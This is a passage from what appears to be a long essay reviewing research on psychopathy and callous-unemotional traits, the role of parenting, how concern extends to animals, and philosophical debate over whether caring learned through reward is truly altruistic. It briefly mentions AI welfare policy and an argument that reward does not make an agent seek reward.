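Mark Dadds and colleagues suggested instead that these children look too little at other people's eyes, where fear mostly shows. In a 2006 study, boys with high callous-unemotional traits were poor at recognising fearful faces, but improved when the researchers told them to look at the eyes. A baby who seldom looks at its mother's eyes would miss many chances to learn about feelings. But eye-tracking studies have since given mixed results, and where a boy looks can't explain why he misses the fear in a voice or doesn't want to join in with laughter. In the laughter experiment, the hearing regions of the brain responded normally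 in all three groups, so the boys with high traits had evidently heard the laughter.

A third possibility is that people with psychopathy can respond to others' feelings but usually don't. In 2013, Meffert and colleagues scanned 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men while they watched films of one hand hurting or caressing another. While watching, the offenders showed less of the brain activity that appeared when the men were touched in these ways themselves. When the researchers asked the men to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. Christian Keysers, who worked on the study, compared this to a switch for empathy that seems to be off by default (*Getting Psychopaths to Empathize*, The Scientist).

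Shane and Groat found something similar in 67 people on probation or parole, 15 of whom scored 30 or more for psychopathy. These 15 responded less than the others when they simply watched unpleasant pictures. But when asked to increase their emotional response, they showed more activity in several brain regions linked to emotion, and their own ratings rose too.

Instructing people to imagine another person's pain does not always remove differences in how their brains respond to it. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (2013), 121 prisoners imagined painful injuries happening to themselves or to someone else. When they imagined another person in pain, those with more of the core emotional features of psychopathy had weaker responses in the amygdala and insula. Among prisoners who scored high on psychopathy, these features were also associated with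 activity in the ventral striatum, though this does not necessarily mean they enjoyed the thought.

The "switch" is also better evidence about shared feeling than about concern. A man who vividly imagines pain because a researcher asked him to may still not care about the person in pain. In *The modulation of somatosensory resonance by psychopathic traits and empathy*, male students with high psychopathic traits showed a stronger bodily reaction to seeing a hand in pain than students with low traits, yet reported less empathic concern.

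These studies suggest that many of the people tested probably have at least some ability to respond. For a child's learning, however, an ability he doesn't use without prompting may be as bad as none, because nobody is there to say "feel with her" when he shoves another child. The difference would matter more for treatment, since a parent can teach a child to use an ability he already has.

### Genes, warm homes and orphanages

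Twin studies suggest that genes have a large influence on callous-unemotional traits. In 2005, Essi Viding and colleagues used teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old twins and estimated that genes accounted for about two-thirds of the difference between children with very high levels of these traits and the rest. The home environment that twins shared seemed to make no difference. As with ordinary kindness, the estimate doesn't show how genes influence these traits.

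Díaz-Vázquez and colleagues describe another twin study, of 607 pairs, that is more informative about how callousness develops. Callous children were worse at recognising fear and sadness, and genes that influenced both callousness and recognition accounted for the entire link. We would expect this if some genes weakened the response to others' distress, and that weaker response led to callousness.

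Adoption studies can separate genes from upbringing more directly. In 2016, Luke Hyde and colleagues reported on 561 families who had adopted a child soon after birth. Toddlers whose biological mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour showed more callous-unemotional behaviour at 27 months, even though these women had little or no contact with them. Adoptive mothers who gave their children more praise and encouragement at 18 months largely offset this inherited risk. Because the adoptive mothers were not genetically related to the children, shared genes can't explain the link between the mother's praise and the child's behaviour. But easier toddlers may have attracted more praise, and some of the apparently inherited risk could have come from conditions in the womb.

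This result is compatible with a 1997 study by Wootton and colleagues, although Blair cites that study as evidence that good parenting makes no difference. Wootton's group found that good parenting went with less antisocial behaviour in most children, but not in those who already had callous-unemotional traits. They looked at behaviour once the traits were present, whereas Hyde's group looked at whether the traits appeared. Praise may also work through a different mechanism from a victim's tears. If a parent's pleasure reliably comes with good things, a child who is unmoved by distress could still learn to like pleasing people.

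So a child with a weak inborn response won't necessarily become callous, and the simple prediction about good homes is too strong. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, researchers studied the opposite case, children with no special inherited risk but terrible early care. They randomly assigned 136 young children in Romanian institutions to either good foster families or the usual care. Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues reported in 2015 that, at about age 12, children who had spent time in institutions had more callous-unemotional traits than children who had not. Among boys, those assigned to foster care had fewer of these traits than those assigned to usual care.

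Children were assigned to foster families at random, so this is some of the best evidence that early care affects concern. Caregivers' responses to a child's distress partly explained the benefit, but their general warmth did not. Perhaps a child who is comforted when he cries learns that people should attend to crying. But foster care also changed almost everything else in the children's lives.

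Two children can therefore have the same callous-unemotional score for different reasons. Díaz-Vázquez and colleagues also describe a study of 364 children referred to clinics. High callous-unemotional traits went with poor recognition of emotions in children with little or no history of maltreatment, but the pattern was inconsistent in maltreated children. Mixing the two groups may be one reason why studies of the brain and of responses to faces so often disagree.

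### Treatment through parents

If these children learn little from punishment, rewards should work better. In 2005, David Hawes and Mark Dadds taught the parents of 56 boys, aged four to eight, to reward good behaviour and then to use time-out for bad behaviour. Boys with high callous-unemotional traits responded to rewards about as well as the other boys did, but they responded less to time-out and were less upset by it.

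Eva Kimonis and colleagues designed a treatment based on this difference. Therapists coached parents to be warmer and to rely more on rewards, and taught the children about emotions. In a 2019 trial with 23 families of children aged three to six, conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits declined. The trial had no comparison group, so some children might have improved anyway. Parents who have worked hard at a treatment also tend to see progress.

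Teaching children to read emotions has also had some success. In a 2012 study of 195 children, Dadds and colleagues added this training to the usual treatment for some of them. The training made no difference to the group as a whole, but children with high callous-unemotional traits who received it gained in empathy and behaved better than similar children who had only the usual treatment. This is easier to explain if the children had an ability they weren't using, though they may also have learned a skill they lacked.

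A 2023 meta-analysis of 60 studies by Samantha Perlstein, Rebecca Waller and colleagues found that treatment had no reliable overall effect on the traits. Treatments that involved parenting did reduce them by about a fifth of a standard deviation, enough to move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The behaviour of children with high levels of the traits improved about as much as that of other children, but their problems were worse both before and after treatment.

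## How concern extends to strangers, animals and other sentient beings

People who respond strongly to distress close to them don't respond to all distress. A father who rushes to comfort his daughter after a fall may eat bacon while reading about an earthquake abroad, and feel little for the pig or the victims. Other people send money to strangers or campaign for the welfare of hens. If concern grows out of signals that evolved around babies, relatives and companions, an account of its development has to explain why it can extend to strangers and animals, and why it often doesn't.

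Concern could spread in at least three ways. An inborn detector may respond to any animal with the right features. Concern for one individual may extend to others that seem similar. People may also accept a principle, such as that all suffering matters, and connect it to feelings they already have.

### Animals that look or sound like babies

Inborn detectors can be very crude, like the one that leads a chick to approach a stuffed polecat. Kittens share much of the human baby schema, and *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception* reports that these features make both human and animal faces look cute to children. Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, point out that mammals and birds sometimes adopt the young of another species, citing wild capuchin monkeys that took in a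 marmoset. Cuckoos depend on such mistakes to get other birds to raise their chicks.

Natural selection may tolerate these mistakes because a stricter detector might lead a parent to ignore its own crying infant, which could then die, whereas stopping to stroke a kitten takes only a minute. But a detector of this kind can explain concern only for creatures with a suitable face or voice. It doesn't explain why people worry about lobsters, or about strangers they have only read about.

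### Concern that spreads by similarity

Suppose a girl has come to find it unpleasant when her dog Rex is in pain, with a learned value of −1. Four features contribute equally to this value: the animal is Rex, it has fur, it has an expressive face and it cries out. If the value of another animal's pain is the sum of the features it shares with Rex, her concern will spread like this:

| Animal in pain | Features shared with Rex | Value of its pain |
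|---|---|---|
| Rex | all four | −1 |
| Unfamiliar dog | fur, face, cry | −0.75 |
| Pig | face, cry | −0.5 |
| Lobster | none | 0 |

These values might not last. When an unfamiliar dog yelps in the park, the girl's brain predicts something bad, but nothing bad happens to her. Byrnes argued, against Millidge, that brains soon unlearn such false predictions. The values could last if similarity also affects what sets off the inborn circuit for sympathy, as *Social drives 1* suggests. If the girl's brain classes the unfamiliar dog as somebody in pain, the circuit produces a real negative reward signal each time, so the prediction is accurate and isn't unlearned.

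On either account, people should feel more for species that resemble humans, as Millidge predicted. Miralles and colleagues tested this by showing 2,347 European adults pairs of photographs drawn from 52 species, including humans, four plants and a fungus. About half chose the organism in each pair whose feelings they thought they could understand better. The rest chose the one they would save first if both were about to die.

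A species' score was the proportion of times people chose it. Scores for understanding ranged from 0.12 to 0.91 and were lower for species whose last common ancestor with humans lived longer ago. This decline stopped at about 600 million years, which roughly separates jawed vertebrates from all other life. Scores for saving followed a similar but gentler curve, and the correlation between the two sets was 0.87.

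A photograph doesn't show how closely a species is related to us, so people were presumably responding to appearance, which doesn't always match relatedness. The coelacanth, for example, is a fish more closely related to us than to a trout, but it looks much more like the trout. Animals with no obvious head, such as scallops, scored about as low for understanding as fungi and plants.

A few species didn't fit the pattern. People were far less willing to save a tick than other animals they found equally hard to understand, and far more willing to save an oak. They were also surprisingly willing to save the great white shark, given that it is a dangerous fish. What people know and feel about a species evidently matters, as well as how human it looks.

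Domestic animals, which Miralles and colleagues left out, provide a harder test. In *Children Value Animals More Than Adults Do*, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2024) asked Polish children and adults to choose which of two tracks a runaway train should take, with Lego figures of people, dogs or chimpanzees on the tracks. Both age groups chose to save humans over chimpanzees more often than over dogs, even though the adults rated chimpanzees as more intelligent than dogs. The pleasure people get from living with dogs might explain this preference, but likeness to humans can't.

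### Children who would save the dog

Young children favor people over animals less than adults do, Wilks and Caviola (2021) found. This is close to the opposite of what many philosophers and psychologists have supposed, which is that children start out caring about a narrow circle of beings and widen it as they grow up. *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* describes how 207 American children aged five to nine, and 222 adults, were asked which of two sinking boats they would save. They could also say that they couldn't decide. The table shows how many saved the person when one boat held one person and the other held one animal, along with the results of the Polish train experiment.

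| Choice | Children who saved the person | Adults who saved the person |
|---|---|---|
| Person or dog, United States | 35% | 85% |
| Person or pig, United States | 57% | 93% |
| Person or dog, Poland | 58% | 83% |
| Person or chimpanzee, Poland | 72% | 89% |

The difference between American and Polish children is smaller than it looks, because many American children couldn't decide, whereas almost every Polish child chose. Of the American children who did choose between a person and a dog, 56% saved the person. When the choice was between one person and 100 dogs, 71% of all the American children saved the dogs, while 61% of the adults saved the person.

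In a second experiment, Wilks and Caviola asked 61 children what a man who always does the right thing would do. Their answers were similar to those in the first experiment, so the children weren't simply naming their favourites. Children and adults also gave similar ratings of how clever humans, dogs and pigs are and how much they can suffer, so different beliefs about animals' minds probably don't explain the result.

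Adults might still give more weight than children to intelligence. To test this, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, told American and Spanish participants a story about magic snow that had made some monkeys as clever as people. All the people and monkeys in the story were equally able to feel pain. Participants chose whom to save, and the researchers scored each choice as −1 for the person, 0 for not deciding and +1 for the monkey. When the person and the monkey were equally clever, American adults averaged −0.62 and children −0.14. The Spanish averages were −0.60 and −0.18. When the choice was between one person and five monkeys, however, Spanish adults and children did not differ reliably. The American experiment didn't include that choice.

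Wilks and Caviola suggest that adults pick up their strong preference for humans from their society, perhaps in adolescence. That seems plausible, but these dilemmas measure only how people rank humans against animals. Adults may care about a dog as much as children do but feel a stronger obligation to people. The dilemmas are also hypothetical, so a child gives up nothing by choosing to save a dog.

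Children's regard for animals may be partly learned. Many city children meet animals mainly in stories, where they talk and wear clothes. *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction* argues that young children learn to think of animals as like people in societies where contact with animals is rare, and that children elsewhere don't necessarily think this way. All the children who were given these dilemmas lived in Western countries, so children who help to raise and slaughter animals might answer quite differently.

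The belief that animals have feelings is more widespread. Neldner, Maurits and colleagues (2026) interviewed 1,025 children and adolescents and 190 adults in 33 communities for *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind*. According to their model, a child of nearly 11 has a 97% chance of saying that animals have feelings. Among children who think so, the chance of saying that those feelings are like a human's is 65%. Among children who think that animals have thoughts, the chance of saying that those thoughts are like a human's is only 9%. Most people who eat pigs therefore probably think that pigs feel something.

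### Pets and dinner

Pets give children many chances to learn that good things happen when an animal is happy. A dog that wags its tail is about to play, much like a father who comes home in a good mood. Hawkins and Williams surveyed over a thousand Scottish children for *Childhood Attachment to Pets* (2017) and found that those who were more attached to their pets had more positive attitudes towards animals.

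It isn't clear whether having pets makes children care more about animals. In Wilks and Caviola's first experiment, children who regularly spent time with dogs gave more weight to both dogs and pigs than other children, as we would expect if concern spreads by similarity. But neither difference was reliable in the smaller second experiment, and contact with the animals didn't predict Polish children's choices. Families that are fond of animals may also be more likely to get a dog.

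Children learn to love some animals while learning that others are food. McGuire, Palmer and Faber (2022), in *The Development of Speciesism*, asked people in England to sort pictures into boxes for food, pets and objects. One of the pictures showed a farm animal, which was a pig, a cow or a chicken. Among 9- to 11-year-olds, 56 put the farm animal with food and 53 put it with pets. Among adults aged 29 to 59, 132 put it with food and 32 with pets. The children thought people should treat pigs about as well as they treat other people, while the adults thought pigs deserved worse treatment. The age groups agreed on how well people should treat dogs.

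Participants in the sorting task were asked what people do with the animal, so some of the difference may reflect what children know rather than what they approve of. But *How children and adults value different animal lives* also found that only older children and adults valued animals by their usefulness as food. Only adults considered an animal's capacity to feel, so people seem to gain reasons both to care about animals and to withhold concern as they grow up.

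Many people feel torn about eating animals. McGuire, Bagus and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age*, asked 289 people in Britain whether it is okay to eat animals, and why. Children were more often opposed or unsure than adolescents and adults, and less likely to argue that eating meat is natural or that farmers can slaughter animals humanely. About a third of the participants whose reasons could be classified gave two conflicting arguments, such as that we need meat to stay healthy but that animals don't deserve to die for it. McGuire and colleagues suggest that people may use such reasoning to ease the conflict between caring about animals and eating them.

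### How people withhold concern

*Social drives 1* lists five ways sympathy can fail to arise, and any of them could happen to a commuter who passes a man sleeping in a doorway. The commuter may not notice the man. He may notice only a heap of blankets and never think of the man as somebody with feelings. He may see the man as a threat, or feel that the man has nothing to do with him. Or he may tell himself that the man has a bed in a hostel and prefers the street.

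Sympathy for the man would be unpleasant, so the commuter has a motive to see him in one of these ways. Reward learning could make this a habit. If the thought "he'd only spend it on drink" ends the commuter's discomfort, it's more likely to come to mind the next time he passes the man. Some arguments for eating meat may also catch on because they relieve discomfort.

Seeing someone as an enemy should have different effects from seeing them as less than a person. In Byrnes's theory, an enemy's suffering is rewarding, but only if you recognise that they are suffering. If you don't see someone as a person, you should be indifferent to them. Since there is no point in humiliating something that can't feel shame, guards who humiliate prisoners seem to regard them as enemies, even if they call them animals. The Israeli and Palestinian adolescents whose brains at first responded to both sides'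 pain also seem to have recognised their opponents as people.

In *Dehumanizing the Lowest of the Low* (2006), Harris and Fiske found some evidence of the more indifferent kind of dehumanisation. They scanned ten people who were looking at photographs of members of various social groups. Part of the medial prefrontal cortex usually becomes active when we think about other people. It became active for every group except those that people regard as both hostile and incompetent, such as drug addicts and homeless people. The sample was tiny, and a missing response on a scan doesn't prove that the participants had stopped seeing these people as human.

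Distance makes it easy for people to feel little concern for others, even when they have no hostility toward them. One reader of *Social drives 1* mentioned the finding that people often feel more for a single identifiable victim than for thousands. Byrnes replied that a news report about a faraway earthquake is several steps removed from the sights and sounds that trigger the inborn circuit. A photograph of one crying child removes some of those steps, but a larger death toll doesn't.

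#### Avoiding the effort

Empathy can also be hard work. *When does empathy feel good?* (Ferguson, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2021) reviews experiments in which people repeatedly choose between two decks of cards. They then see a picture of a person and, depending on the deck, are asked either to describe the person's expression or to feel what the person feels. People tend to avoid the empathy deck and say that it takes more effort.

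People avoid empathy even when the stranger in the picture is happy. Sympathy with suffering may well be unpleasant, as Byrnes says, but that can't explain why they also avoid sharing joy. Uncertainty seems to be part of the reason, because people chose empathy more often after the researchers told them they were good at it.

Participants were also more willing to empathise if they were paid or if the other person was somebody they loved. When they imagined a loved one in distress, they chose empathy about half the time, although it felt just as demanding as empathy with a stranger. Wanting to show good character predicted willingness to empathise with strangers in all three studies that asked about it, while believing that good character involves empathy predicted it in only one. This fits Byrnes's idea that the wish for approval keeps people's attention on suffering they would rather ignore.

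Ferguson and colleagues conclude that empathy feels good because of what follows from it, such as closeness or praise, and not in itself. But the card task removes the chance to help as well as the chance of praise, so choosing not to share the feelings of a person pictured on a card doesn't deprive that person of anything. The avoidance also isn't universal, since the healthy adults in the amygdala study by Scheffer and colleagues chose to focus on a child's feelings about half the time.

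### Sympathy for the wrong things

People can also feel sympathy for things that don't need it. Byrnes gives the silly example of someone who works to improve the welfare of teddy bears. More seriously, people who campaign for insects are wasting their time if insects can't feel anything, though Byrnes takes no position on whether they can. He adds that anxiety can produce such concern. Someone with a nagging worry that insects are suffering on a huge scale may come to believe they are because that would explain the worry.

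Even sympathy for a being that can suffer can lead to the wrong action. A sociable woman may drag her shy friend to a party because she would enjoy it herself. Strong sympathy for one person can also lead someone to neglect others, or to make that person feel better now in a way that causes a worse problem later.

People already disagree about whether sympathy for AI systems is misplaced. Byrnes thinks it was in the case of Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA after becoming convinced that it was sentient. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models* (October 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models on October 8, 2026. The ban, which took effect on November 12, covers only extreme cases, not ordinary frustration,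 dark fiction or research. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and don't suffer. He also argues that telling models in training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (December 2026). Our sympathy is a poor guide to whether an AI system suffers, because a chatbot that talks fluently about being sad can arouse it whether or not it feels anything, while a system that did suffer might arouse none if it had no face and never spoke.

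### Whether argument can widen concern

Perhaps reason can correct our feelings when they overlook beings that suffer or respond to things that don't. The philosopher Peter Singer made the best-known case for this in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He accepts that evolution gave us concern for relatives and for those who return our help, but argues that reasoning extends our concern further. Anyone who defends their conduct to a group has to offer reasons that others could accept, and "because it benefits me" isn't one. Once I admit that my interests count no more than my neighbour's, I need a reason to limit my concern to my village or country. If what matters about pain is how it feels, I can't consistently limit my concern to my species either.

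Singer calls the failure to take that last step *speciesism*, by analogy with racism. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* separates the question of whether speciesism is wrong from whether people are speciesist, and finds strong evidence that they are. People gave humans more protection than animals even when the humans had no capacity to suffer. Reasoning may push people towards Singer's conclusion, but most have not yet accepted it.

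The opposing view goes back to David Hume, who argued in the 18th century that reason alone can't move anyone to act. Reason can show the girl who loves Rex that pigs suffer much as dogs do, but this will affect her only because she already minds when Rex is hurt. *Social drives 1* gives a modern version. When we reason about morality, some thoughts appeal to us and others repel us, and Byrnes thinks this is largely due to the rewards of sympathy and approval. A principle such as "we should prevent suffering" can then gain value of its own, and the girl can apply it to lobsters, which share none of Rex's features.

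Byrnes uses the same point against the psychologist Paul Bloom, whose book *Against Empathy* (2016) recommends "rational compassion" instead of empathy. Byrnes agrees with much of Bloom's practical advice, such as being more impartial and weighing costs against benefits. But he thinks rational compassion grows largely out of the feelings that Bloom criticises.

Blair's evidence gives some support to Hume's side, since children with psychopathic tendencies seem to learn which acts are forbidden without coming to care about the harm those acts cause.

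Hume's defenders have more trouble explaining people who follow an argument against their inclinations, such as someone who loves bacon but gives it up. They can say that the discomfort of being a hypocrite outweighed the pleasure of the bacon. That may be true, but if any motive counts as a feeling, no behaviour could show that Hume was wrong. Both sides can agree that feeling supplies the motive and that reasoning changes what the feeling applies to, but they still disagree about whether the argument alone could move someone with no feeling for others.

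Learning about an animal can change how people feel about it, even without a moral argument. Ragusa (2025) says in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species* that people often feel more compassion for octopuses or bees after learning how clever or cooperative they are. Such facts make an unfamiliar animal seem more like us, so similarity may explain much of the increase in compassion.

Arguments can change behaviour too, at least a little. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 university students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity, and examined campus food receipts for about 500 of the students. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied the meat question, and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

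Some of these students had also watched a film about the subject, which might have affected their feelings directly. In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), all the students read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism, and half also saw footage from factory farms. The two groups were about equally likely to say afterwards that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, so the footage wasn't necessary to change students' opinions, though it may have had some extra effect on what they bought. But most of the students presumably disliked animal suffering before the class began, so the result is consistent with Hume's view. The receipts also don't show whether the students had come to care more about the animals or only wanted to live up to a principle they had accepted.

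## Whether caring that began in reward is for the other's sake

A student who stops buying meat after an ethics class may do it for the animals, for the sake of a principle or to think well of herself. If reward shaped all of these motives, one might suspect that they amount to the same thing. The suspicion rests on a short argument:

1. Reward signals shaped all of a person's motives.
2. If reward shaped a motive, then reward is what the person ultimately wants when acting on it.
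3. So everyone ultimately wants only their own reward.

The conclusion is a version of *psychological egoism*, the view that people ultimately act only for their own benefit. In an example from May's *Psychological Egoism* (2011), Pam saves Jim from a burning office building. An egoist would say she wanted some benefit for herself, whether or not she knew it. The 17th-century French writer La Rochefoucauld called even the most disinterested love "a kind of bargain" (quoted in Daniel Batson, *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, National Humanities Center, 2009). *Psychological hedonism* is the version of egoism in which the benefit is always pleasure or relief from pain.

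### What causes a desire and what it is for

Step 2 is mistaken because the cause of a desire need not be its object. Suppose a man wants to see the Alps because his grandmother told him stories about them. The stories caused his desire, but he wants to see the mountains, so another story wouldn't satisfy him. Similarly, a girl may have come to want her father to be happy because his good moods led to games, but she may now want him to be happy even if no game follows.

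Philosophers distinguish *instrumental* desires, for things we want as a means to something else, from *ultimate* desires, for things we want for their own sake. The usual definition of altruism, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, requires an ultimate desire for someone else's well-being. It doesn't depend on where the desire came from. It also doesn't require sacrifice, so a comforting hug can be altruistic even if the person giving it gives up nothing.

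Piccinini and Schulz (2018), in *The Ways of Altruism*, think altruism should be classified partly by how the desire behind it arose. They regard reward learning as an egoistic way of producing desires, because it evolved to help each animal's own reproduction and even sea slugs have it. But it can produce an ultimate desire for another's welfare, and they call acting on such a desire *nonclassical altruism*. Classical altruism comes mainly from inborn dispositions, such as an urge to soothe a crying baby. If Byrnes is right about sympathy, most human concern is probably a mixture of the two.

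Piccinini and Schulz add that reward can strengthen an altruistic desire only after the desire has occurred, so something else must produce the first one. That seems right for instrumental learning. In Pavlovian learning, though, a person only has to think of the other's happiness first. Zhang and Hackel's participants didn't need to want the cartoon character to be happy before their own gains gave value to the idea of its happiness.

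### Butler, Hume and Mill

Joseph Butler, an English bishop, gave the classic reply to egoism in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). He pointed out that many pleasures depend on wanting something other than pleasure. When your friend recovers from an illness, you are delighted because you wanted her to get better, and someone who cared only about his own pleasure would get none from the news. Butler also noted that people who want revenge want their enemy to suffer, which is a desire for neither their own good nor the enemy's, so egoism could be false even if nobody were ever kind.

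The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson object in *Unto Others* (1998) that the desire for pleasure could still come first. You may have wanted your friend to recover because you expected to enjoy it. Some pleasures, such as a newborn's first taste of sugar, also need no earlier desire. Butler's argument is more convincing against the common mistake of confusing two kinds of hedonism, which Batson and Shaw separate in *Evidence for Altruism* (1991). The weak kind holds that getting what we want always brings pleasure, and the strong kind that pleasure is always what we want. The weak kind may be true, but it doesn't support the strong one.

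Hume described how we come to share another person's feelings. When he saw signs of an emotion in someone's voice or gestures, he formed an idea of that emotion, and the idea then became the emotion itself. He called this *sympathy*, though it is closer to emotional contagion, and Heyes's theory of learned matching explains it in much the same way. Hume also gave a good example against egoism. A mother ruins her health nursing a sick child, and when the child's death frees her from nursing, she dies of grief. An egoist can say that she nursed the child to avoid the grief, but then has to explain why the death grieved her so much.

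John Stuart Mill came closest to the view that reward can produce unselfish desires. In *Utilitarianism* (1861) he compared virtue to money, which we first want for what it buys, but which a miser comes to want even if he will never spend it. Likewise, a child may at first be good to win praise, and later want to be good for its own sake. Mill thought conscience developed in a similar way. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, he described it as a pain we feel when we violate a duty, covered with associations from fear, religion and self-esteem.

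But Mill remained a hedonist. He held that people who want virtue for itself want it because having it pleases them or lacking it pains them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia counts him as an egoist. His example of the miser also shows that a desire can persist without its original purpose and still not be admirable.

### Wanting reward and wanting what brings it

The philosopher Carolyn Morillo defended something close to step 2 in *The Reward Event and Motivation* (1990), arguing that the only thing we want for itself is a certain kind of event in our own brains. People pursue food, music and their children's happiness, which have little in common except that each can set off this event. Rats will also press a lever repeatedly for electrical stimulation of the brain's reward pathways, even when no food or company follows. It seems simpler to suppose that we want one thing with many causes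 than that we want many unrelated things.

The lever pressing is weaker evidence that the rat wants the reward signal than it seems. A reward signal strengthens whatever behavior led to it, so a rat would press more often whether or not it wanted the signal. Morillo also identified the reward event with pleasure, but Berridge's experiments on rats suggest that one can occur without the other.

Timothy Schroeder drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of evidence in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). On his theory, you want something for itself when your brain treats it as a reward, so that perceiving or thinking of it contributes to the signal that drives learning. If the thought that your friend is well has this effect, you want your friend to be well for its own sake. The signal helps make this a desire, but it isn't what you want.

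If Byrnes's circuit exists, Schroeder's theory implies that people really do want their friends to be happy, because the thought of a happy friend produces a reward signal. The theory's implications are less clear when a friend's happiness only predicts some later reward, because a brain can treat something as a sign of reward without treating it as a reward.

Suppose a father could take a pill that would make him certain for the rest of his life that his missing daughter was safe. If he wanted only the reward of believing she is safe, he should take it. Most fathers would presumably rather keep looking. Sober and Wilson discuss a similar thought experiment and warn that it doesn't refute hedonism. A hedonist can say that the father refuses the pill to escape the horror he feels at the idea of taking it. That is possible, but it is hard to explain why the idea horrifies him without mentioning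 that he cares what happens to her.

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that learning from reward doesn't by itself give an agent the goal of getting more reward. The essay is about AI, and in one example, a trainer presses a button whenever a machine puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that just led the machine to do this, which were about rubbish and bins. The machine might later work out what the button does, but it has no motive to seize it, because the presses never strengthened any thought about getting the button pressed. Shard theory applies the same reasoning to people.

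The argument depends on what the learner was thinking about when the reward came. A machine that presses the button out of curiosity might well start wanting to press it again, as some people who try a drug start wanting more. Someone who notices how good it feels to give may start giving for the feeling. So step 2 is false as a general rule but could be true of a particular person, or even of most people.

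### Whether evolution would favour altruistic motives

Sober and Wilson argue that evolution probably gave us some altruistic desires because they are more reliable than hedonistic ones at getting parents to help their children. An altruistic parent wants to help once they notice that the baby needs it. A hedonistic parent has to notice the need, become upset and believe that helping the baby is the best way to feel better. If each step works 95% of the time (an invented figure), the altruist wants to help 95% of the time and the hedonist 86%. Sober and Wilson think that parents most likely have both kinds of motive, since one can work when the other fails.

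In *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, Stich finds none of Sober and Wilson's arguments convincing. The hedonist's extra steps are a weakness only if parents could easily lose the belief that helping will make them feel better. Evolution might have fixed this belief so firmly that no experience could change it.

Piccinini and Schulz emphasise the effort of working out when helping will benefit the helper. Before each kind act, an egoist would have to estimate whether the other person is likely to return the favour, which is often impossible. An animal may do better if it simply wants certain others to do well. They expect reward learning to produce this desire when the benefits of helping differ from one generation to the next but stay fairly steady within a lifetime. A young wolf, for example, could learn whether the members of its pack can be trusted to share. This supports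 the idea that reward could produce altruistic desires, but it doesn't show that such a process evolved, only that it would be useful.

### Taking Elaine's place

Batson tried to find out by experiment what people want when they feel empathic concern. Batson and Shaw illustrate the method with Suzie, a music lover who is suddenly charming to her rich colleague Frank. He can't tell whether she likes him or hopes he will take her to a concert. Then her father sends her two tickets, and she invites John instead. Since she no longer needs Frank to get to the concert, her choice shows that she was charming to him because she wanted to go.

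In a 1981 experiment, Batson and colleagues had 44 female students watch another student, Elaine, do a task while receiving electric shocks. The students believed they were watching her live, but they were watching a recording of an accomplice. Elaine appeared to find the shocks very uncomfortable. After her second trial, she said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to them, and the experimenter asked the watching student whether she would take Elaine's place.

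The researchers told half of the students that they could leave if they said no, and the other half that they would have to watch eight more trials. To vary empathy, they had shown each student a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. For half of the students, her answers were very similar to their own, and for the rest they were very different. The table shows how many students offered to take the shocks.

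| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seems very different (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seems similar (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

People who help only to end their own discomfort should help less when they can leave. Students who had little in common with Elaine did help less when they could leave, but those who felt similar to her usually still offered to take the shocks in her place.

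Each figure comes from only 11 students, but further experiments with other ways of escaping and a different person in need produced the same pattern. The pattern changed when the researchers described the shocks as clearly painful, though harmless: even students who felt a good deal of concern helped less when it was easy to leave. This suggests that concern for a stranger has limits, but it doesn't show that the concern is selfish, because fear of pain can outweigh a real desire to help.

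Leaving the room may not stop you from thinking about Elaine. A person who expects the memory to keep upsetting them has a selfish reason to help even when they are free to leave. Stocks and colleagues (2009) therefore varied how easily people thought they could put the person in need out of their minds. Those who felt concern helped more, even when they expected this to be easy.

### Cheering oneself up and feeling at one

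Robert Cialdini, another psychologist, suggested that concern makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. Walking away from Elaine would not cheer them up. His group made people sad and gave them a fake drug, telling half of them that it would keep their mood from changing for a while. Sadness increased helping only among those who thought their mood could still improve. Batson's group responded in 1989 by leading some people to expect that something else would soon lift their mood. Those who felt concern still helped, although they didn't need to help to feel better.

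Cialdini, Brown and colleagues then proposed, in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, that we help people in whom we see part of ourselves. They asked 90 students to imagine that a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative had just been evicted. The students chose how much they would help, from doing nothing or handing over an apartment guide to much more demanding help, such as having the person to stay for a week. The researchers measured *oneness* by asking the students to pick which of seven pairs of circles, each overlapping to a different degree, best represented the relationship, and to rate how much they would use "we" to describe the two of them. Once the analysis took oneness into account, concern no longer predicted how much help the students would offer.

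Batson's group found flaws in this work and ran two experiments that avoided them. In both, concern did lead to helping. Cialdini's group replied in *Does empathy lead to anything more than superficial helping* that concern by itself produces superficial help at best. Maner, Luce and colleagues, in *The effects of perspective taking on motivations for helping*, again reported no evidence for altruism after controlling for other motives.

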